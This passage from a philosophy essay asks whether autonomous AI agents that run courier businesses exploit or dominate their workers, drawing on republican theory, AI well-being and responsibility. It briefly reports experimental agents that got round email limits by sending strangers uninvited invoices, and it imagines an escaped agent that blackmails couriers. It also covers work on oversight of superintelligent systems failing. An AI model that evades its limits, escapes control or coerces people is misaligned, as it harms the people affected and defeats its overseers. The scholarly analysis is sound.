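A hidden human can have power over the couriers without gaining anything. For example, when algorithms supervise warehouse and delivery workers, a company has usually chosen the software's targets and can change them. On the facilitation view, the company dominates the workers through the software, much as a slaveowner might dominate slaves through an overseer.

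In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) makes a similar argument about social media and advertising. Platform companies can shape what people see and believe, and users have little power to hold them to account. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears targeted advertisements will spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master.

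This example is weak because Pettit requires dominators to be aware of their power, and probably nobody at the advertising company knows that the man exists. Hamilton gives a better example: Elon Musk complied with requests from Turkey's political leaders to censor some posts on X before an election. In that case, an identifiable person made a decision that Turkish users could not control.

Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think automation could reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will, so replacing an official with one can remove a dominator. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm might simply transmit the will of the people who made it, and they want citizens to be able to challenge its decisions. Hamilton therefore sees their view as compatible with the claim that people dominate others through algorithms.

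Maas has identified both developers and AI systems as sources of domination. In the dissertation *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas argues that developers dominate the people who use or are affected by their systems in healthcare and other core sectors. Three things contribute to this: who gets to make decisions, the technical limits of AI systems, and social structures that give developers more power than users. In a shorter paper, however, Maas describes domination as a relation between the AI system and the person subject to it. Maas argues that people increasingly depend on AI systems for their basic liberties, while weak regulation leaves nobody able to hold the systems to account. Maas traces this to an "innovation-friendly" approach to technology.

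If developers are the dominators, whether the couriers in OWNERLESS have a human dominator depends on how the agent runs its AI model. Suppose the agent rents the model from its developer. The developer could withdraw the model tomorrow and end the couriers' jobs, or alter it so that the agent assigns shifts differently. On Pettit's account, the developer doesn't dominate the couriers until it knows that it has this power over them. If the agent instead runs its own copy of a freely available model, the developer can't withdraw or alter that copy. Any human dominator would then have to be someone else, such as the company that hosts the agent.

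### Economies that need people less

Hamilton worries that a few people will have too much power over everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which power slips away from people in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.
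2. AI can take over more and more of these roles, and each firm or government has its own reasons to let it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them.
4. The changes can reinforce one another. For example, a state that gets its revenue from AI companies may write laws that suit those companies.

Even if nobody plans any of this and no AI system rebels, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). If delivery agents paid most of the taxes in the couriers' town, for example, the council would have less reason to listen when couriers asked for a minimum wage.

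Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they think that people can have it to different degrees. Nobody controls the world economy, and a courier has never had much influence over it, but a courier who can find another job and vote for a new council still has some control to lose. This counts against a general reply to warnings about losing control, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), that humanity never had control.

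A more serious objection is that institutions often support people whose work they don't need. Pensioners receive money because the law entitles them to it and voters want to keep that law. Shareholders receive dividends without working at all. If people kept their votes and property, an economy could stop needing their labour and still serve them. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that voting and property rights protect people only while states uphold those rights, and that states may also come to need people less. The disagreement is about how long legal rights can survive without economic power behind them. Pensions are some reassurance, but the evidence comes only from societies that still need most people to work.

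The couriers' position would also depend on which kind of power they lost. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, and Kulveit and colleagues are not, but the distinction is useful in both cases. In MARKET, poverty could incapacitate the couriers even if no AI system dominated them. Bales also argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, but a town could end up full of badly paid couriers without it.

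### Practices that nobody ordered

MARKET assumes that many agents can settle into a harmful pattern without instructions. Two of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment suggest how this might begin. The lab had told them only to make as much money as they could. The agent that sent 50 invoices and the one that spammed job seekers had both reached limits on how many emails they could send. They got round the limits by sending strangers invoices, which the payment company Stripe emails itself. In its written reasoning, the first agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell.

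The two agents ran on different AI models, so a quirk of one model doesn't explain why they behaved alike. The firms Kuch describes adopt unfair practices because their rivals do, but these agents may have done so because they had the same goal and met the same obstacle. Two agents are weak evidence about a whole market, though, and the experiment doesn't show that agents copy one another.

In the same way, if several delivery agents needed to cut costs, each might stop paying couriers for the time they spend waiting at restaurants, and this could become a practice even though no owner had asked for it. Someone could still be responsible. Bottleneck Labs didn't order the invoices, but it chose the goal and could stop the agents.

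### Which variants exist

- OWNED exists. Andon Labs and Skyfall AI both have agents that run businesses for them, although Andon Labs guarantees its workers' pay and none of these agents is known to treat people as badly as the couriers' does.
- OWNERLESS is near. Agents can already earn money, pay for computing and hire people, and on Spore.fun they run where their deployers can't stop them alone. None of the systems described here does all of this with no person directing it or sharing in its takings.
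- MARKET is hypothetical. Hyperdimensional predicts that ownerless agents doing online gig work will underbid one another until they earn just enough to keep running, which is half of the story. The other half is a large group of AI buyers with no people behind them, and nothing like that exists yet.
- WASTE is hypothetical as a lasting arrangement. It would be easy to make an agent send its takings to a wallet that nobody can open, but a real agent has to pay for computing. Unless someone had paid its bills in advance, it would soon stop.

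## Whether an AI agent can itself exploit or dominate

Suppose there is no person behind the agent in OWNERLESS. The owner is dead, the agent runs its own copy of a free AI model, and the company that hosts it doesn't know about the couriers. If anyone exploits or dominates the couriers, it must be the agent. On most definitions, the agent exploits them only if it gains from them. It can dominate them without gaining, but on the republican view it must have something like a will of its own to do so.

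### What a machine could gain

The agent keeps 10 dollars from each hour of a courier's work and spends it on computing. We could call this a gain because the agent acquires resources, because it meets its goals, or because its life goes better.

The agent clearly acquires resources, since the money goes into a wallet that only it controls, but acquiring resources probably counts as a gain only for something that has goals. A parking meter takes in money, and nobody thinks it gains. Being able to spend the money doesn't seem to be enough either, because a vending machine that automatically orders new stock out of its takings doesn't seem to gain. The agent seems different because it spends the money in pursuit of something.

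In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems have goals in the full sense of wanting things. Their main example is a 2023 experiment with AI agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combined a language model with text files that recorded what it had observed and what it wanted. The model picked out the relevant memories, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

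Whether the agent wanted a party depends on what a desire is:

- A desire may be a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. The agent had that disposition.
- Having a desire may mean that others can make good sense of one's behaviour by attributing the desire. It is hard to make sense of all those invitations without mentioning the party.
- A desire may be a representation inside the agent that causes its behaviour. The agent had one, written in English.
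- A desire may partly consist of a tendency to have certain experiences, such as pleasure at the thought of the party. If the agent had no experiences, it was at most a borderline case.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories of desire favour their conclusion. If they are right, a delivery agent that plans around the goal of staying in business wants to stay in business, and it gains in the subjective sense from the computing that helps it do so.

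### Whether its life goes better

An objective gain requires more than this, because something has to be good for the agent in itself and in the way that matters morally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that growing is good for a plant in some sense, but they don't think plants therefore have well-being. They consider what each of the three main theories of well-being implies about AI agents.

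Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. On some accounts, pleasure is a particular feeling, or a quality that varies across experiences as loudness varies across sounds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language agents have anything like this. On other accounts, pleasure depends on desire. For example, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. Engineers could build something similar into an agent by having it assess after each action how far that action advanced its goals. It is hard to believe that this would be enough for pleasure, because a company's quarterly report also represents how well the company is meeting its targets, and people don't think companies feel pleasure.

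Desire theories, on which a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, are more favourable to machine well-being. But not everything we are disposed to pursue seems good for us. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, although he has no interest in listening. Chris Heathwood therefore thinks that only things we find genuinely appealing contribute to our well-being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an AI agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning from its basic goals. But the man might also reason about how to reach a radio on a high shelf, and turning it on would still do nothing for him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the man's basic goal is abnormal, but they would then need to explain what makes a goal normal for an AI agent whose owner wrote that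 goal in a file.

Objective-list theories say that certain things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for anyone who has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Whenever it works out how to make a new item, it saves the instructions in a library and later combines them to make harder items. On one version of the theory, developing one's capacities in this way is what makes a life good. The delivery agent could likewise use its computing power to get better at planning routes. A common objection to these theories is that a person might not care about something on the list. The objection seems even stronger if the agent can't care about anything.

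| What makes a life go well | Does the computing make the agent's life go better? |
|---|---|
| Pleasure, understood as a feeling | Probably not |
| Pleasure, understood in terms of desire | Possibly, if the agent keeps track of how well its desires are satisfied |
| Getting what one wants | Yes, if the agent wants to stay in business |
| Getting what one finds genuinely appealing | Doubtful |
| Knowledge and achievement | Yes, if the computing helps the agent learn or achieve something |
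| Any of these, but only for conscious beings | Not unless the agent is conscious |

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of all three theories don't imply that current AI systems have well-being. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues that we should still treat consciousness, or more precisely sentience (the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain), as a requirement for welfare.

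The requirement is plausible in the couriers' case. If the agent feels nothing and then loses its computing power, it is hard to say who is worse off. People can be worse off without feeling it, for instance when a friend secretly betrays them, but they can feel other things, so the example doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all could be badly off.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have settled the matter, and if exploitation requires an objective gain, a courier can't know whether the agent exploits her until someone does. It would be strange if her complaint about her own wage depended on what it is like to be the agent, if it is like anything. Moral questions often depend on difficult facts about minds, such as whether a lobster feels pain when we boil it, but in that case the facts are about the possible victim.

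### Exploitation by companies

When people accuse a clothing company of exploiting its seamstresses, nobody asks whether the company has experiences, because companies can be exploiters without feeling anything. So perhaps an AI agent can also gain, in the sense exploitation requires, without having experiences. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, draws a similar parallel about agency. He points out that companies are also artificial agents, though they run on people instead of electronics, and that economists routinely explain what companies do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit.

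An organization can seem to exploit people even when it has no shareholders, which counts against the obvious reply that "the company gains" is shorthand for its shareholders' gains. Imagine that a foundation owns a mine and pays desperate people very little to work there. Its deed forbids it to give money to anyone, so all the profit goes into opening more mines. The trustees are unpaid and take no pleasure in the work. It would still be natural to say that the mine exploits the miners, even if we couldn't name anyone whose life goes better as a result.

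We are less confident that the arrangement is exploitative if the profit is never used. If the deed required the trustees to bury the profit as gold bars and never dig it up, some people would more readily call the arrangement cruel or pointless than exploitative. But the agent in OWNERLESS spends its takings on continuing the business, like the foundation that opens more mines.

However, people still run the foundation. The trustees set the wage, and we may be thinking of them when we accuse the mine of exploitation. Suppose software gradually replaces all the trustees, while the wage stays the same and the profit still pays for new mines. If the mine gained before, it presumably still gains. But it is no longer clear that anyone is taking advantage of the miners, because that seems to require an agent. The comparison with companies therefore supports the view that meeting a goal is enough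 for a gain, but it doesn't show that software can be an exploiter.

### A friendly master

The question of agency also arises for domination, where most of the debate has been about machines far more capable than a delivery agent. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that superintelligent computers, meaning computers far smarter than we are, might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has welcomed the idea. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

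1. We should want to be free.
2. We are not free if anything dominates us.
3. Something dominates us if it can interfere in our choices and we have no control over whether it does.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would reject step 1, and steps 2 and 3 come from Pettit's theory. Step 4 needs more defence, because a friendly machine's power might seem harmless. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for our own good is still a dictator. Even if the machine asked us what we want before it acted, we might not control it. Citizens control a government partly because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening, and Sparrow doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence. We also couldn't look it in the eye as an equal.

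Luck replies by applying the same argument to God instead of the machine. Following the philosopher Richard Swinburne, he defines God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know which action is best and have no irrational impulses to prevent it from acting that way, so it would be perfectly good. But it could still interfere in our choices without our control, and we couldn't overthrow it or meet it as an equal. The same steps therefore lead to the conclusion that we should not want God to exist. Anyone who wants a good God to exist, including an atheist who would like to be wrong, must reject one of them.

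Some people will accept this conclusion. Believers call God "Lord", and a consistent republican could say that having even a perfect lord is a loss of freedom. So the comparison is awkward for Sparrow only if his readers feel sure that God's existence would be welcome.

Luck himself rejects step 1. He thinks we should want to be as free as possible, but not so free that nothing could stop us from doing something terrible. In his example, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A superintelligence that can't act against our interests would let us do it, while one that can would stop us. The future in which we are stopped is clearly better. But the example works because all of humanity has become corrupt, so no human institution could intervene. In ordinary cases, police officers can stop a murderer without unchecked power over everyone.

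His other example is parenting. He cites Gheaus, who argues that we couldn't stop parents from dominating their children without destroying things that matter more to the children, such as intimacy. But children grow up, and a court can remove them from a dangerous home, whereas humanity might never outgrow a superintelligence and no court would have power over it.

The outcome of this argument, however, hardly matters to whether a machine can dominate people, because Luck doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. He argues that domination by the right kind of agent might be worth having, but he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

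The delivery agent's power comes from the lack of other jobs in town, not from great intelligence. But step 3 applies to it in the same way. If it is the sort of thing that can interfere at will, it would dominate the couriers even if it never cut a shift.

### Whether software has a will

List offers a way to decide whether an AI system can act at will. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

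- It acts on beliefs and desires.
- It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether it meets them, we ask whether we can explain its behaviour properly without assuming that it does.

Suppose the agent stops giving a courier Friday shifts after concluding that she is often late. For List, this conclusion makes the difference if she would have kept the shifts without it and would still have lost them in slightly different circumstances. But if she would have kept them had the agent drawn up the rota in a different order, its conclusion doesn't explain why she lost them. Real agents may sometimes fail this condition, as Luna seems to have done when it lost track of its own attendance policy.

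List doesn't think it matters whether the underlying software is deterministic. We explain a woman's vote for a party by her preferences, and we assume that she could have voted differently, even if every event in her brain had a sufficient cause. In his view, the alternatives that matter are those at the level at which we describe someone as choosing, and the same applies to a machine.

He excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them without mentioning choices. A chess program is just a function that takes each position on the board to the next one. But every program is a function from inputs and internal states to outputs. If such an explanation only has to exist in principle, the delivery agent fails the test too. If people have to be able to use the explanation, the agent probably passes, but so may a strong chess program, since its opponents can anticipate its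 moves only by assuming that it is trying to win. This weakness in the test may not matter much for domination, because a chess program has no power over anyone's life and wouldn't be a dominator even if it had a will.

Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, thinks we should see them as collaborators of the humans who start, supervise and manage their work. That describes many AI tools, but in OWNERLESS nobody is left to supervise or manage the system's work.

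List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. An agent can dominate others without that capacity. For example, an eight-year-old king could have unchecked power over his whole court while still being too young to blame for how he used it.

### Power it could not want to use

According to Sparrow, we could stay free alongside a superintelligence only if it *could not* act against our interests. Engineers might try to achieve this by making it unable to want to act against them, but Sparrow suspects that such a system would not be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most of us are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Luck's answer seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that can't want to interfere still has the *power* to interfere.

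A version of the delivery agent with no function for dismissing couriers has no power to dismiss them. A version that has the function and could form the desire to use it, but prefers to keep everyone on, is like the kindly slave master. A version that has the function but can't form the desire to use it is harder to classify. It could be like someone with a phobia, who lacks the power, or like a master with a conscience, who still has it.

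Whether the agent dominates the couriers seems to depend on how it could change. If an ordinary software update or a cleverly worded message could remove the obstacle, the couriers depend on something they can't control, and they may be under the power of whoever can send the update. If removing the obstacle would require building a different agent, it is more like a missing function. Sparrow doubts that we could make a superintelligence this reliable. Leaving the function out of a delivery agent would be much easier.

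### Escaped agents and registered ones

Gädeke would also ask what supports the agent's power. In her example, a mugger in a park dominates only those people whom society would let him get away with mugging. Her test is meant for relationships between humans, but we can extend it to machines by asking what would happen if a courier called for help.

Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and runs on computers it broke into. It hires couriers under a stolen name and threatens to publish their private messages if they quit. One courier goes to the police, who trace the agent, and the owners of the computers delete it. The agent was dangerous, but its power lasted only until someone found it. On this test, it is like the mugger in a just society and doesn't dominate anyone.

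An agent might act through a registered company, perhaps one of the companies without members that Bayern thinks American law allows. If it stopped offering a courier shifts and she complained to the police, they would tell her that the company may hire whom it likes. If she kept a parcel in protest, they would come to arrest her. Courts, banks and the police would all uphold the agent's power, which wouldn't depend on the agent hiding. This would be structural power in Gädeke's sense, if a machine can hold such power.

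So on this test, legal recognition can make an agent more of a dominator. A government that gave AI agents the right to make contracts would strengthen their power over the people they hire, unless it also gave those people rights against the agents.

Others object to what the law expresses. Vincent Chiao, quoted in *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022), thinks a law of slavery is objectionable because it marks the slave as not the master's social equal, not because of what it lets the master do. On this view, whether the couriers' situation is objectionable depends on how their town treats other workers. If office staff have a right to a human hearing before dismissal and couriers don't, the law ranks the couriers lower, whether or not the software has a will.

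### Automation without discretion

Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation can make people freer. Laws don't apply themselves. If the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", officers have a lot of discretion, and the people they meet depend on how they use it. Pettit thinks this is acceptable if citizens control the law and can contest what officers do. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone the police have searched without consent will disagree. By contrast, a camera that issues tickets for running red lights has no will or moods and applies the same rule to every driver.

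This argument is convincing for cameras, but less so where the law is vague. To apply "reasonable suspicion", a system would have to weigh how someone was behaving, the time of day and much else, as an officer does when using discretion. Software that clearly has no will can take over easy decisions, but a system capable of these harder ones may have a will of its own, and people would then depend on it instead of on the officer. Sparks and Jayaram mention advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will" only in a footnote, as remote from their concerns, though it is less remote now than it was in 2022.

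Sparks and Jayaram also acknowledge a drawback of automation. It removes a two-way vulnerability that they think may be part of what makes people equals. When an official judges us, we can blame and resent the official in return, and most officials feel it. We can criticise an automated system, but resenting it seems out of place, so a courier who loses her shifts to a machine may have nobody to be angry with.

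Their argument does suggest a remedy for the couriers. Suppose the town requires delivery businesses to follow a published rule under which couriers choose their shifts in order of seniority, can be dismissed only after five missed shifts, and have a right of appeal. The couriers no longer have to please the agent, because it no longer has discretion over who works, but it still keeps 10 of every 16 dollars.

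### A gap in ability

That remedy is available because the agent's power comes from its control over jobs, which the town can regulate. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers power that comes from an agent being far more capable than its overseers. When an institution dominates people, republicans usually recommend narrowing its mandate, overseeing it more closely or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this advice "loses its target" if the gap in ability is itself the source of domination.

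Rost contrasts a superintelligent system with a central bank. The bank's economists know more about monetary policy than most legislators, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But legislators might be unable to follow a superintelligent system's explanations, judge its performance or enforce a penalty. All the checks would then fail together, because they all depend on humans being able to evaluate it. A legal power to override the system would mean little if nobody could use that power in practice. Rost concludes that we need a new theory of what it would mean for people to contest such a system's decisions.

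We might object that Rost has built the result into the premises by judging a system humans can't understand against standards that require them to understand it. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the standards aren't impossible to meet. This is a reasonable defence of the standards, but it is still unsurprising that a system defined as beyond human understanding fails them.

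A more serious difficulty is that superior ability does not by itself confer power. Many slaves were cleverer than the masters who dominated them. A highly capable machine without access to money, networks or people couldn't interfere with anyone. Rost could answer that a sufficiently capable system would find a way to get access, for example by persuading its overseers to grant it. If so, Sparrow is right that we couldn't resist a superintelligence, and changing the rules would not help. The delivery agent is far less capable than this, and its host could easily switch it off.

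### Easier to dominate than to exploit

An AI agent may therefore qualify as a dominator more easily than as an exploiter. To dominate the couriers, it needs a will and unchecked power over their work, but it doesn't need to be capable of benefiting from anything. On most accounts, it must also gain in order to exploit them.

Requiring an exploiter to gain makes almost no difference if meeting a goal counts as a gain, because anything that passes List's test for a will already has goals. The requirement makes a large difference if a gain requires well-being, because an agent that feels nothing could still make plans and dismiss people. Wood's definition doesn't require a gain.

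Ferguson also requires an exploiter to believe that its gains wrong the exploited, or to be culpably unaware that they do. If the delivery agent has no capacity for moral thought, it can't believe that its gains wrong the couriers, and we can't blame it for failing to realise this. So it wouldn't exploit the couriers even if it had well-being. A dominator doesn't have to meet either condition, as the example of the child king shows.

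By Vrousalis's definitions, an agent can dominate without exploiting but can't exploit without dominating. Kolodny's view, by contrast, implies that a machine could never subordinate anyone, but it doesn't rule out a machine with well-being exploiting people.

Exploitation may also occur without domination under the seniority rule. On Pettit's account, the agent no longer dominates the couriers under that rule, but it still pays them 6 dollars an hour. If exploitation is an unfair division of benefits, the agent may still exploit them, provided it gains. The asymmetry therefore concerns what *kind of thing* can dominate or exploit. It doesn't imply that every powerful machine that exploits people also dominates them.

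### Verdicts on OWNERLESS

The table assumes that the agent makes its own plans, knows it can dismiss the couriers, and operates openly through a registered company. It also assumes that 6 dollars is an unfair wage.

| View | Does the agent exploit the couriers? | Does it dominate them? |
|---|---|---|
| An exploiter must meet a goal | Yes | n/a |
| An exploiter must have well-being, which requires consciousness | Only if the agent is conscious | n/a |
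| Wood | Yes, if software can make use of people in the relevant sense | n/a |
| Ferguson | Only if it gains and either believes that it wrongs them or is to blame for not realising it | n/a |
| Vrousalis | Only if it dominates them and benefits | Yes, if software can have power over people in the relevant sense |
| Pettit, with List's test for a will | n/a | Yes |
| Gädeke's test, extended to machines | n/a | Yes, because the law upholds its power |
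| Kolodny | n/a | No, because it is not a natural person |

The charge that an AI agent dominates a courier is easier to defend than the charge that it exploits her. With access to the agent's records, her lawyer could probably show that the agent can dismiss her, that it takes this into account when it plans, and that nobody can overrule it. The lawyer could also show that the agent kept 10 dollars an hour and spent it on computing, but not that the computing benefited the agent.

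## Who owes what when nobody gains

Suppose a lawyer takes the couriers' case. If she claims exploitation, she has to look for a person who gained and could give the gain back. If she claims domination, she has to find a power over the couriers that a court or council could limit or remove. When the agent has no owner, she may find the power but no money, or money that nobody can reach.

### What a court could recover

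Restitution requires a wrongdoer to give up a gain, while compensation covers a victim's loss, and the amounts can differ. Once a courier in OWNED has worked 1,000 hours, the owner has made 10,000 dollars from her work. An even split would have paid her 10 dollars an hour instead of 6, or 4,000 dollars more in total. If the owner's only wrong was to take too large a share, he should give her that 4,000 dollars. If he had no right to profit at all from her lack of options, he should give up the whole 10,000.

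In OWNERLESS, the agent has spent most of the money on computing. If it has 500 dollars left when a court freezes its wallet, 20 couriers with equal claims get 25 dollars each.

| After 1,000 hours | Where the 10,000 dollars went | What restitution could recover | The courier's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWNED | To the owner | Up to 10,000 dollars | 4,000 dollars |
| OWNERLESS | Mostly on computing | Whatever the agent still holds | 4,000 dollars |
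| MARKET | To the AI buyers, as savings | Whatever the buyers still hold | 4,000 dollars |
| WASTE | Into the locked account | Nothing | 4,000 dollars |

The shortfall is the same in every row, so the couriers could ask for compensation whatever happened to the gain. But it is less obvious who should pay them when there is no gain.

A court or council can limit an agent's power even if it can't recover any money. In WASTE, the town could give every courier a right to appeal against dismissal while the account stays locked. Someone would have to hear the appeals. If the council instead appointed a manager who could dismiss couriers at will, the couriers would have a new master. Switching the agent off would end its power but also the couriers' jobs, and their next best option is worth only 4 dollars an hour.

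### Innocent beneficiaries

If the wrongdoer can't pay, the lawyer might turn to people who gained without doing anything wrong. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, they can owe something to the victims of the injustice that benefited them. Butt defends this principle in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*. The title quotes David Hume, who objected when a contractor charged him for house repairs he had never agreed to. Butt accepts that nobody should be able to force a benefit on you and then sue you for the price, but he thinks benefits from wrongdoing are different.

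In Butt's main example, a woman leaves a gardener 1,000 pounds and a note asking him to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the gardener cuts the hedge next door instead. The man who lives there, who is on holiday, had meant to order the same peacock from the same gardener at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted, and then the woman explains what happened. Butt thinks he should give her the 1,000 pounds.

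Butt reports that this example divides audiences sharply. To persuade the doubters, he appeals to consistency. If a bully steals a child's ball and throws it over a neighbor's fence, and the neighbor says the theft was wrong but won't give the ball back, it is hard to believe that he really condemns the theft. Butt also suggests that some people resist the principle only because "obligation" makes them think of courts. He offers them a weaker claim, that people can be blameworthy for keeping such a benefit, whether or not anyone may force them to give it up.

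The duty arises only when the wrongdoer can't put things right, for example because he is dead, and it ends once the victim is no longer worse off because of the wrong. Beneficiaries don't have to make themselves worse off than they would have been without the wrong. In one version of OWNERLESS, a computing company makes an extra 80 cents an hour because of the low wage. After 1,000 hours it would owe a courier at most 800 dollars, which leaves 3,200 dollars of her shortfall unpaid.

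Whether someone has benefited also depends on what we compare her position with. Suppose a courier earns 6 dollars an hour with the agent and her best alternative is worth 4. On the usual comparison, which is with that alternative, she has gained from being underpaid. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* describes Butt's solution, which is to compare her position with one in which everyone had dealt with one another justly and by consent. If a just wage is 10 dollars, she has lost 4 dollars an hour.

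Robert Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), argues that we should reject the principle as implausible. He agrees that innocent beneficiaries often ought to help, but thinks that other moral reasons frequently explain why. Critics have also called the principle unfair. Suppose the computing company's owner makes 800 dollars from the couriers' low wages, while her sister wins 800 dollars in a lottery. Both are lucky, so it seems arbitrary that only one has to pay. It also seems arbitrary that a courier should get help when an equally poor neighbour who slipped on the ice gets none.

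*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* replies with the case of a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to win promotion. As a result, some men who had no part in the discrimination get promoted. They seem to owe something to the women at the firm in particular, not just to anyone who has had bad luck. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, also argues that beneficiaries can have an extra reason to help the victims when the benefit and the harm come from the same injustice. By contrast, *On corrective and distributive requirements* argues that the beneficiary pays principle is defensible only as part of distributive justice, which concerns who should have what, and not as a way of correcting wrongs.

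The law firm example is persuasive, but the principle concerns benefits from wrongdoing, and it may not apply to OWNERLESS because the agent may not be capable of wrongdoing. Butt suggests extending the principle to losses that nobody culpably caused, though he thinks the reasons to pay would then be weaker. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* describes such a case, in which a village takes fish from a river and stores them in the snow, with no way of knowing that the supply could run out. When a village downstream goes hungry, the first village ought to share its stores, although it isn't to blame.

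This works because the village still has the fish. If they had rotted, the villagers might have other reasons to help, but they would have no benefit to give up. The couriers in WASTE are in the same position, since nobody has the 10 dollars. Other principles may then determine who pays, though *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* allows that some costs may be nobody's responsibility to bear.

Following the philosopher David Miller, Malmqvist and Szigeti list four other possible grounds for a duty to put things right: being to blame for the problem, having caused it, belonging to the same community as the victims, and being able to help. None of these requires the person to have gained anything. If an engineer knowingly helped the owner design the couriers' pay system, she could owe the couriers something even if she worked for free.

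### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) looks for a kind of responsibility that doesn't depend on blame. Her example is an American retailer that buys clothes through an importer. The importer deals with a Philippine exporter, which hires a contractor. The contractor divides the work among factories, and some of them send it out to people's homes. The workers' wages often come to less than 6 percent of the shop price. But the factory owner may be close to bankruptcy and unable to pay more, much like the delivery agents in MARKET.

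Under what Young calls the liability model, we hold someone responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Strict liability, a variant, applies even if they didn't intend the harm or couldn't control it, as when one person's property accidentally damages another's. Young wants to keep the liability model for factory managers who break the law or hire thugs to beat workers. She thinks it is inadequate for the rest of the system because it treats a wrong as a departure from normal conditions, when normal conditions may be the problem, and because finding one party guilty tends to clear everyone else.

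Iris Marion Young's social connection model makes everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including its victims, responsible for helping to change it. The aim is to prevent further injustice, not to make up for past harm. People can decide for themselves how to help, but they have to work with others, because nobody can change a structure alone.

Young offers four considerations, which she calls parameters, to help people work out what to do. Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, lists the final versions as power, privilege, interest and collective ability. We can apply them to MARKET in a region where every human is a courier on 6 dollars an hour:

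- Power: people who can influence the process should concentrate on what they can change. Couriers who sit on the town council could vote for a minimum wage.
- Privilege: nobody qualifies, because no human is doing well out of the arrangement.
- Interest: the couriers have the most to gain from a change, and they probably understand better than anyone how the agents treat people.
- Collective ability: people who already belong to an organisation can use it. A union or a church could bring the couriers together.

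Young gives privileged people special responsibilities because they can adapt to change without serious hardship, not because they are to blame. If there is no privileged group and everyone is poor, the people who have to act can't easily afford to. A courier who strikes for a week of five 8-hour days loses 240 dollars. By the same reasoning, the AI buyers would be ideal to charge if they were people. A minimum wage of 10 dollars would cost them about 4 dollars more an hour, and if they have no welfare, they would suffer no hardship.

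Young's model has a further problem in MARKET, because it bases responsibility on taking part in the process, and nearly all the participants are machines. In a region with more human participants, a doctor who never orders deliveries might have no responsibility, while the couriers would have a great deal. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility, and that it seems important only because of other facts about participants, such as whether they benefit or can help. Young could reply that the doctor does take part, because she votes for the council that lets the agents operate. This seems right, but it makes "taking part" so broad that it hardly distinguishes the doctor from anyone else in town.

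Martha Nussbaum has a different objection. If a council has a responsibility to help the couriers this year and does nothing, next year it is guilty of that failure. Young seems to deny this, since her model doesn't assign blame for the past. Smyth defends Young by arguing that her concept of responsibility works like the word "tomorrow". "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. Similarly, the council can be responsible now without being at fault later.

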